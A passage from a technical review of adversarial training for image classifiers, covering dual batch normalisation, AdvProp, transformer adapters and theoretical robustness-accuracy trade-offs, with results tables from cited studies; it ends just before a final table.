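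Network size may also matter, since ResNet-18 and WideResNet did best with different shares under otherwise similar training. The evidence is thin because ResNet-18's best robust accuracy was only 0.3 points above its second best, and Hou and Liu report a single figure for each mixture. WideResNet's steady decline over four mixtures is harder to attribute to chance.

Finally, the researchers had different goals. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness, and saw no reason to give up 1.3 points of clean accuracy when robustness had stopped improving. Xie and Yuille mainly studied robustness, so they did not count a 15.7-point loss of clean accuracy against removing the clean images.

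## Why do mixed batches fail under strong attacks, and does separate normalisation help?

A network trained on mixed batches often learns to withstand little beyond the short attack used in training. In 2019 Xie and Yuille attributed this weakness to batch normalisation and restored robustness by giving clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers. Later experiments confirmed that separate layers work but cast doubt on this explanation. Separate layers are also hard to use in practice, because one set makes the network accurate, the other makes it robust, and the system must select one without information on whether anyone has tampered with the image.

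### How batch normalisation works

Most networks in these experiments are convolutional. They pass an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Batch normalisation rescales each channel before the next layer uses it:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

The layer computes two statistics from each training batch, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned parameters, like the network's other weights. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

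Suppose that a channel averages 2 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 on adversarial images, with a standard deviation of 2. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66. Subtracting this mean and dividing by this standard deviation gives an average of about −0.3 for clean images and +0.3 for adversarial ones. Normalising each kind with its own statistics would bring both averages to 0. The mixed statistics fit neither kind of image, although Kurakin and colleagues had insisted on mixing the two within each batch.

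### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from different domains, like photographs and sketches, and that one set of statistics cannot serve both. Earlier studies had found that adversarial images produce noisier features, and several groups had built classifiers that could tell adversarial images from clean ones.

They tested the idea with dual batch normalisation, which passes clean images through one set of normalisation layers and adversarial images through another, while sharing all the filters. This gives the network a clean branch and an adversarial branch, either of which can classify any image. They also tried group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes clean and adversarial images. All the networks below are ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

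| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half adversarial, shared batch normalisation | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Half adversarial, dual, adversarial branch | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Half adversarial, group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| All adversarial, shared batch normalisation | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

The adversarial branch was almost as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images, and its accuracy barely changed between 500 and 2,000 attack steps. It also depended less on a strong training attack. When the training attack used only 5 steps, the adversarial branch still scored 31.2% under PGD-2000, while the network with shared normalisation had no robustness.

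However, most of the clean accuracy gained by mixing disappeared. The adversarial branch scored only 2.1 points higher on clean images than the purely adversarial network. The clean branch reached 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training. Group normalisation gave the best combination of clean accuracy and robustness in a single network, with 5.2 points more clean accuracy than pure adversarial training and almost the same robustness.

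In another test, Xie and Yuille took the purely adversarial network and retuned only its normalisation layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so filters trained only on adversarial images had learned most of what clean images require. They don't give the retuned network's robust accuracy. In the reverse experiment, they took a network with ordinary training and retuned its normalisation layers on adversarial images. Its accuracy under PGD-2000 was still 0%, so retuning normalisation layers alone cannot make ordinary filters robust.

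Batch normalisation also caused a smaller problem in pure adversarial training. At the end of training, the variance measured on each batch still differed from the running average on some channels. Normalising with the running averages for the last 10 passes through the data raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%.

### The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *NoiLIn*, re-examined the hypothesis on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 using 10-step PGD, with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. With shared normalisation and a limit of 8/255, the network scored 88.06% on clean images and 49.75% under PGD-10, but 7.03% under AutoAttack.

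The contrast was sharper at 16/255. Clean accuracy was 93.70%, almost the same as a conventionally trained network's 94.0%. Accuracy was 29.86% under PGD-10 but only 0.48% under AutoAttack, so the PGD-10 result made the mixture look much more robust than it was.

The network was both trained and tested on PGD-10, so the test mostly measured resistance to a familiar attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255, the adversarial branch of a dual network lost only about 5 points, so a large gap between results on the two attacks is a warning sign.

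The collapse at 8/255 also weakens the exception Xie and Yuille made for small perturbation limits and simple datasets, since CIFAR-10 at 8/255 meets both conditions. Their evidence came from weaker attacks. Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to measure the robust accuracy of half-adversarial CIFAR-10 networks, and AutoAttack might have lowered it considerably.

### Statistics or learned parameters?

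Dual normalisation gives clean and adversarial images separate statistics and separate learned scales and shifts. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, isolated these two changes on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. When clean and adversarial images shared the statistics, scales and shifts, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared the statistics but had separate scales and shifts, robust accuracy was above 34%, matching full dual normalisation.

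Zhang and colleagues repeated the separation on CIFAR-10 and added the opposite case, with separate statistics but a shared scale and shift.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Branch used in the test | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Only one | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | Adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
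| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| Shared | Separate | Adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Shared | Separate | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% |
| Separate | Shared | Adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

Separate scales and shifts reproduced nearly all of the effect of dual normalisation at both perturbation limits. Separate statistics reproduced most of it at 8/255 but less than half at 16/255. The statistics therefore matter, but they are not the main reason that dual normalisation works.

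The paper doesn't discuss the last row at length. At 8/255, the clean statistics with a shared scale and shift gave 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack. That is 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 3.2 points less robustness than the adversarial branch of the full dual network, from one fixed setting. This setup failed entirely at 16/255, and each figure comes from a single run, but it would be worth testing again on other networks.

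Zhang and colleagues also swapped the branches during training, so that clean images supplied the statistics for adversarial ones and vice versa. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, almost the same as the 22.51% for the usual arrangement (23.14% in some of the paper's tables). If mismatched statistics were the main cause of the failure, the swap should have reduced accuracy sharply.

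If the two-domain account is right, group normalisation should be safe, but the studies disagree on whether it is. Xie and Yuille found that it preserved robustness, while Rebuffi and colleagues found that robustness fell almost to zero unless clean and adversarial images each had their own scale and shift. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which accepts any wrong class instead of aiming at a random one. Zhang and colleagues' result was intermediate, with accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 of 14.50% with a shared scale and shift and 18.30% with separate ones. Sharing batch normalisation is clearly worse, but replacing it with group normalisation doesn't reliably solve the problem.

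### The flaw in the earlier plot

As part of their case for two domains, Xie and Yuille plotted the running means and variances of the two branches on 20 channels and found that they differed widely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the branches also had different scales and shifts in their earlier layers, so even the same image would produce different features in each branch.

To remove this effect, they sent both kinds of image through the same branch and measured the statistics again. The clean and adversarial values nearly coincided. When they sent the same images through different branches, the large gap returned. Most of the difference in the plot therefore came from the learned parameters, not the images.

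They also added random noise of up to 16/255 to clean images. The noise shifted the means and variances about as much as an attack of the same size, yet an ordinary network still classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly and none of the attacked ones. This undermines the claim that the gap between the clean and adversarial domains is unusually large. It also shows that means and variances are a poor measure of how differently a network treats two images, so similar statistics cannot prove that clean and adversarial images are alike in every way that matters.

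At test time, the adversarial branch can use normalisation statistics measured on clean images instead of adversarial ones. With statistics measured by passing clean images through that branch, it scored 46.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255, slightly more than the original 46.19%. With statistics copied from the clean branch, it scored 9.16%, because the statistics have to match the branch's learned parameters.

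### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on mixed data must both classify clean images accurately and resist attack, and that these tasks require conflicting weights. A few separate parameters let the network switch between the tasks. On this view, these parameters need not be in the normalisation layers.

One experiment used a network that shared every layer, including normalisation, except the final one, which turns features into class scores. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the adversarial output layer reached 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% for the fully shared network. Dual normalisation achieves higher accuracy, but this improvement did not depend on separate normalisation statistics.

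They then kept a single shared network and added a loss term that penalises differences between its predictions for the clean and adversarial versions of an image. The term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, about the level of the dual network's adversarial branch. TRADES, an established training method, uses a similar term.

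Adding the term reduced clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86%, the kind of drop that shared mixed training had seemed to avoid. This was still 7 points above the clean accuracy of the dual network's adversarial branch.

Output matching improved robustness much less in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments. They penalised differences between the raw class scores of each pair of images, and accuracy under PGD-2000 rose only from 20.9% to 23.0%. When they trained with a 10-step attack, accuracy stayed at about 3%. The penalty, dataset and test attack all differed from those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the large improvement on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to harder images.

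### Choosing a branch without knowing about the attack

The dual network at 8/255 reaches 94.91% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy, but no single branch achieves both. A car's computer receives no label showing whether a sign is clean or adversarial. Always using the clean branch lets an attacker defeat the system almost every time, while always using the adversarial branch lowers clean accuracy by 12 points.

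A detector could choose the branch for each image. If it recognised 90% of attacked images, wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and made its mistakes independently of the classifier, the combined system would score about 94.3% on clean images and 41.6% under attack. But an attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both it and the clean branch. Every attacked image that passed as clean would reach a branch with almost no robustness, so the detector would need to be robust itself.

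Another option is to blend the two sets of normalisation layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a range of blends in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, using the small network ResNet-26 on ImageNet and measuring robustness against one of AutoAttack's PGD variants at 8/255. With all the weight on the clean layers, the network had 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial layers, it had 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% robust accuracy. Blending removes the need to identify attacked images, but the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains.

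The 2026 network by Hou and Liu replaces the two settings with a continuous range, but the engineer must still choose one in advance.

### Keeping only the clean branch

Engineers who care only about clean accuracy can avoid the choice by discarding the adversarial branch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced this method as AdvProp. For each batch, AdvProp does the following:

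1. Attack the clean images using the adversarial branch.
2. Classify the clean images through the clean branch and the altered ones through the adversarial branch.
3. Add the two losses and adjust the shared filters and both sets of normalisation layers.

After training, only the clean branch remains. The adversarial examples serve as data augmentation, helping the shared filters learn features that ordinary training might miss.

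On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 77.1%, whereas mixed training with shared normalisation lowered it to 73.5%. For EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, AdvProp raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, but shared normalisation already raised it to 85.1%. AdvProp helped EfficientNet-B7 more on difficult natural photographs, raising its accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can represent both kinds of image without separate normalisation. Network design also matters, since even the largest ResNet they tried lost accuracy with shared normalisation.

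AdvProp improves accuracy on ordinary and degraded images, but it doesn't defend against adversarial attacks. The clean branches that Zhang and colleagues attacked had shared their filters with an adversarial branch, as AdvProp's do, and still had almost no robust accuracy. A system trained this way may handle fog or blur better but still be easy to fool deliberately.

The clean-accuracy benefit may not require adversarial examples. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) replaced them in *MixProp* with mixup images, each a weighted average of two clean images. Mixup images take hardly any computation to make, whereas AdvProp with a 5-step attack needs about seven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

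| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup alone | AdvProp | MixProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.68% | 77.54% | 75.06% | 78.05% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 83.40% | 84.10% | 83.76% | 84.58% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 84.84% | 84.92% | 86.18% | 85.64% |

MixProp did best in two of these three comparisons, and AdvProp fell below ordinary training on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that adversarial examples help a network focus on the labelled object in images with busy backgrounds, which are rare in CIFAR-100. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rebuffi and colleagues improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.21% to about 81% using adversarial examples and a different kind of network.

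### Vision transformers and adapters

That network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across the tokens over many layers. It uses layer normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image, so clean and adversarial images never share statistics. If mixed batch statistics were the only cause of the failure, transformers would not fail this way.

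Rebuffi and colleagues trained the transformer ViT-B16 on ImageNet with equal weight on clean and adversarial losses. It reached 82.37% accuracy on clean images but 0% under PGD-40 at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. At a limit of 16/255, it scored 33.60% under PGD-10 but only 1.84% under AutoAttack. When they used separate normalisation scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, the model's robust branch scored 12.44% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 58.02%.

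Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of separate parameters that would prevent the collapse. They call such parameters adapters, meaning small components that let one network serve several purposes. A transformer has a classification token in addition to its patch tokens, and they trained two versions of it, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. This added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

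| ViT-B16 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | PGD-40, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Equal mixture, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Equal mixture, clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Equal mixture, adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Separate normalisation parameters worked about as well as the tokens but added nearly 50 times as many parameters. The similar performance supports the two-task hypothesis. With the adversarial token, the network was still 6.3 points less robust than with pure adversarial training, while its clean accuracy was 0.8 points higher. That is a poor trade-off if the system must always use the adversarial token.

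Raising the adversarial share of the mixture from 50% to 60% by weight improved clean accuracy to 83.76% with the clean token and robust accuracy to 52.19% with the adversarial token. Two attack steps were enough in training, but one-step attacks left the network with no robustness.

Rebuffi and colleagues also avoided choosing between the tokens by averaging them:

$$\phi = b\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-b)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

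The two tokens, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$, are averaged, and $b$ sets the balance between them. An engineer can move $b$ from 1 to 0 to gradually trade clean accuracy for robustness without retraining, but must use the same setting for every image. Averaging two separately trained networks in the same way made their accuracy drop immediately, so the method depends on the shared weights. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a better trade-off but doubled the computation.

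### Training without normalisation layers

Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation. Their method, NoFrost, uses a version of ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its features, which keeps training stable without batch statistics. They trained it on ImageNet with equally weighted clean and adversarial losses, and limited the adversarial perturbations to 8/255.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Two AutoAttack attacks |
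|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Half adversarial, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| Half adversarial, NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost recovered most of the lost clean accuracy without requiring a choice of branch, but its robustness is less impressive. Its accuracy was 9.36% under a reduced AutoAttack that used only two of the four attacks, less than half its accuracy under PGD, and the full set can only lower that figure. PGD with momentum was also unusually weak against it, leaving accuracy at 36.11%, whereas the two kinds of PGD gave results within about 3 points of each other on the other adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The network's gradients may therefore be misleading, in which case even 9.36% overstates its robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues also state that removing batch normalisation harms robustness against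 stronger attacks.

Like Xie and Yuille, Wang and colleagues support the two-domain hypothesis with a plot of normalisation statistics. Their plot compares a network trained on clean images with one trained on adversarial images. All the weights differ between these networks, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to Xie and Yuille's plot applies even more strongly to this one.

### Separate normalisation during training only

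In 2025 a group in Tokyo combined separate normalisation with a matching term and kept only the adversarial branch. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, call their method AR-AT. The clean branch exists only to guide training, so the finished system has one branch for every image. For an original image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the loss is

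$$a\,L(f(x'), y) + b\,L(f_{\text{clean}}(x), y) + c\,D\big(h(z'), z\big).$$

Here $f$ is the adversarial branch, $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean one, and $z'$ and $z$ are their internal features. A small added network $h$ predicts the clean features from the adversarial ones, and $D$ measures the prediction error. Training treats $z$ as fixed in the last term, so the adversarial features move towards the clean ones without pulling the clean features towards those corrupted by an attack.

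After each pass through the data, the weight $a$ becomes the clean branch's training accuracy and the weight $b$ becomes $1-a$. The adversarial loss therefore receives more of the classification weight as clean accuracy rises, for example 90% when that accuracy reaches 90%.

On CIFAR-10, AR-AT improved both clean accuracy and robustness to a strong attack, AutoAttack at 8/255, in a single branch. With ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under attack, averaged over five runs, while Waseda and colleagues measured 83.77% and 42.42% for ordinary adversarial training. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, the figures were 90.89% and 50.77%, compared with 86.06% and 46.26%.

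Separate normalisation accounts for only part of this. In simplified ResNet-18 versions without $h$ or the changing weights, a shared network with two-way feature matching scored 82.93% on clean images and 46.50% under AutoAttack. Separate normalisation raised these scores to 84.35% and 47.96%, and also holding the clean features fixed raised them to 85.51% and 49.30%. Zhang and colleagues' shared network, trained on the same dataset with the same limit but without matching, scored 7.03%. The training details differ, but the size of the gap suggests that matching does more than separate normalisation to prevent the collapse.

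The clean branch of AR-AT reached 92.84% accuracy on clean images but only 1.98% under PGD-20. Discarding this branch lowers clean accuracy by 5 points. Waseda and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and caution that the method may not apply directly to transformers, which have no batch normalisation to split.

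## Must robustness cost clean accuracy, and when is the cost worth paying?

Nearly every robust network described so far was less accurate on clean images than it could have been with ordinary training. For some kinds of data, no network can avoid this loss, however many training examples it has. We don't yet know whether the loss is avoidable for photographs, but at least part of it seems to come from limited data and imperfect training. Accepting the loss makes sense only if attacks are frequent or harmful enough, and a short formula gives the attack rate above which it does.

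### A problem with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature, the strong one, equals the class with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $n$ features are weak. Each equals the class multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

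A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them is very reliable because the noise cancels. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of the average matches the class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for class +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 for class −1. Its sign is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

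The theorem turns this into a limit on every possible classifier. If the clean error rate is at most $e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e.$$

It requires that $p$ is at least 0.5 and that the attacker can change each feature by at least $2\eta$. It doesn't depend on the type of classifier or the amount of training data.

In the proof, an attacker always reverses the weak features. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and $v$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The clean error rate is $pu + (1-p)v$.

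After the attack, an example of class +1 with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean example of class −1 with an incorrect strong feature. The classifier treats the two alike, so it is right about the attacked example whenever it would be wrong about the clean one. The same holds for the other combinations of class and strong feature, so accuracy under this attack is $pv + (1-p)u$. Multiplying the clean error rate by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pv + \frac{p^2}{1-p}u$, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack when $p \ge 0.5$.

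For $p = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy, as long as the attacker changes each feature by less than 1.

### The mixture as an assumed attack rate

Suppose that an attacker alters a share $q$ of all inputs. The average error rate is then

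$$(1-q)\times\text{clean error} + q\times\text{error under attack}.$$

This has the same form as the mixed training objective, with $q$ in place of the weight on the adversarial loss. Training on a mixture therefore optimizes the network for a particular attack rate. Equal weights correspond to an attack on half of all images, and the usual weighting of Kurakin and colleagues, 23% adversarial, corresponds to an attack on nearly one in four.

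The correspondence is only approximate because training minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so one very confident mistake can outweigh several narrow ones. The correspondence still explains why a mixture that gives good robustness may be a poor match for a road where almost every sign is clean.

### The break-even attack rate

Compare an accurate classifier with a more robust one that loses $a$ points of clean accuracy and gains $b$ points of robust accuracy. At an attack rate of $q$, the loss costs $(1-q)a$ points of average accuracy, and the gain adds $qb$. The two are equal at the break-even attack rate,

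$$q^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In the example with $p = 0.95$, moving from 99% clean and 19% robust accuracy to 95% on both lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 76. The break-even rate is 4/(4 + 76), or 5%. The table includes an intermediate classifier that also reaches the theorem's limit.

| Attack rate | Average accuracy, 99% clean and 19% robust | Average accuracy, 97% clean and 57% robust | Average accuracy, 95% clean and 95% robust |
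|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 77.0% | 95.0% |

The best classifier uses the weak features as fully as possible below 5% and ignores them above 5%, so the intermediate classifier is never the best choice.

The switch is abrupt because the decision depends only on which features to trust when the strong one and the weak ones disagree. They disagree either when the example is clean and its strong feature is wrong, a share $(1-q)(1-p)$ of cases, or when somebody has attacked an example whose strong feature is right, a share $qp$. Trusting the strong feature is better when the second share is larger, which happens exactly when $q$ exceeds $1-p$, here 5%. A mixture with 6% of its weight on adversarial examples would ideally produce the same classifier as one with 60%.

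Real networks change more gradually, presumably because images contain features of many strengths. In the half-and-half experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary training gives the best average accuracy up to an attack rate of about 17%, the equal mixture is best from there to 54%, and pure adversarial training is best above that. The equal mixture is therefore the best of the three at a 50% attack rate, which matches the share of adversarial images in its training.

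These rates depend on the attack used in the test. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained about 45 under PGD-20, so its break-even rate is 15%. If a stronger attack cut the gain to 35 points, the rate would rise to 18%.

### When errors have different costs

An error under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it costs $c$ times as much, the formula becomes

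$$q^* = \frac{a}{a + cb}.$$

With $c = 10$, the break-even rate falls from 5% to 0.5% in the artificial example and from 15% to 1.7% for the CIFAR-10 network.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) presents a special case of this calculation. It assumes that every attack succeeds against an ordinary classifier and that attacks cause no extra errors in a robust one. If all errors count equally, the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

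That assumption favours robust classifiers. If robust accuracy rose by only 45 points, as on CIFAR-10, an attack rate of 1% would justify a loss of just 0.45 points of clean accuracy, about half the loss that Raff and colleagues allow. They nevertheless advise most companies against robust training, partly because it also takes far more computation. They make an exception for cases where the costs differ greatly, such as loan fraud, where an attacker may move the money beyond recovery. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), written from the perspective of people who build defences, similarly argues that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

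### An attacker who chooses when to strike

The formula treats attacks as if they arrived at random and at a fixed rate. A deliberate attacker breaks this assumption in two ways.

First, the attacker can choose the inputs on which an error does the most damage. Suppose a car classifies a million images, and 100 of them, or 0.01%, are adversarial. If all errors are equally harmful, that is far below the 5% break-even rate. But if all 100 show the stop sign at a busy crossing, where an error is 10,000 times as harmful as an average clean error, the break-even rate falls to about 0.0005%, and robustness is well worth the loss in clean accuracy.

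Second, the attack rate can depend on the classifier. People have more reason to attack a network that is easy to fool, so a low rate in the past, perhaps against a different system, is a poor guide. For every extra 1% of inputs attacked, the average accuracy of the 99%/19% classifier falls by 0.8 points, while the 95%/95% classifier's stays the same. A designer who can't put an upper limit on the attack rate therefore has a strong reason to prefer the 95%/95% classifier.

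*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) treats the attack rate as a property of the environment and proposes retraining the defence when that rate changes. Its CIFAR-10 defences, trained with attacks making up half of all queries, lost 0.4 to 1.1 points of clean accuracy when the attacks stopped. Retraining may keep up with a slow change in the attack rate, but it can't respond in time to an attacker who strikes only once.

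### Are photographs different?

The trade-off in the artificial problem follows from how its creators generated the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that photographs lack the property that causes it. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value, and compared it with the usual perturbation limits.

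| Dataset | Usual limit | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad classes, leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

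If any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists for perturbation limits below $r$. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. This works because an attacked image is less than $r$ from its original, so it is more than $r$ from every image of another class. The usual perturbation limits are all below half the measured distance between classes, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

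They acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not all possible images. This gap in the argument is serious, because data from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, noise alone makes any two examples differ by well over 1 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs a change of only 0.06. A finite sample would therefore look widely separated, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Two photographs can likewise differ a great deal in one pixel and still be hard to tell apart robustly.

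Constructing the ideal classifier also requires every possible image of each class, so its existence doesn't help anyone train it. Yang and colleagues blame the remaining loss on current methods, particularly their poor performance on images outside the training set. As a test, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points but robust accuracy fell slightly.

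Whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy matters in practice because a self-driving car mostly encounters ordinary signs. If robustness always reduced accuracy on them, the car's designers might be tempted to do without robustness.

### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that people can't see the usual perturbations, so they classify images without a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy must therefore come from how networks learn. They show that too little training data can cause this loss, even when every adversarial example has the right label and the model can represent the right answer.

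Their simplest case predicts a number from three inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and some third value. The only training example reveals the third weight, and the learning method picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example in which the first two inputs are both 1 shows that their weights add up to 1, and the method splits the total equally, giving 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the average error on that data goes up.

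More training examples would determine both weights and remove the problem. In line with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Adding unlabelled images also narrowed the gap.

Tsipras and colleagues observed what looks like the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the dataset grew. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues mention theoretical work by Min and others in which, for weak attacks, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. For attacks strong enough to change the true class, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

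*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasises the amount of training data. It concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that work on new images.

### Too simple a network

A network may also be unable to represent a robust solution. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with $n$ features, each of which equals the class (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. Adding up the features gives a very accurate classifier when $n$ is large. But the sum is on average only about $0.02n$ on the correct side of zero, so an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift it by $0.5n$ and flip the prediction.

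No classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features can solve this. Among those that simply add up some of the features, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant $\gamma$ above zero, so as the clean error approaches 0, the error under attack approaches 100%. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes the attack.

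A second construction shows that the extra complexity can be very large. One easily altered feature contains the label, and the remaining features determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the easily altered feature, but a robust one has to compute the function.

These examples prove that limited capacity can cause a trade-off, but they don't prove that it does in image networks. Mądry and colleagues' very small networks fit the explanation, since adversarial training made them useless. But Raghunathan and colleagues point out that large networks can fit even randomly labelled data, so lack of capacity can't be the full explanation.

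### Exact results for Gaussian data

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact best robust classifier for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes under an $L_2$ limit of $\epsilon$. The classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and equal spread. The best robust classifier is the same as the best ordinary classifier for a problem in which $\mu$ is shortened by $\epsilon$, which brings the means closer together.

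If the classes are equally common, both classifiers put the boundary halfway between the means, and robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. If one class is rarer, the robust classifier's boundary shifts further towards that class, and no classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. More data, more computation or a deeper network would not remove this trade-off.

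Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, means at +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 0.5. Their formulas give these accuracies:

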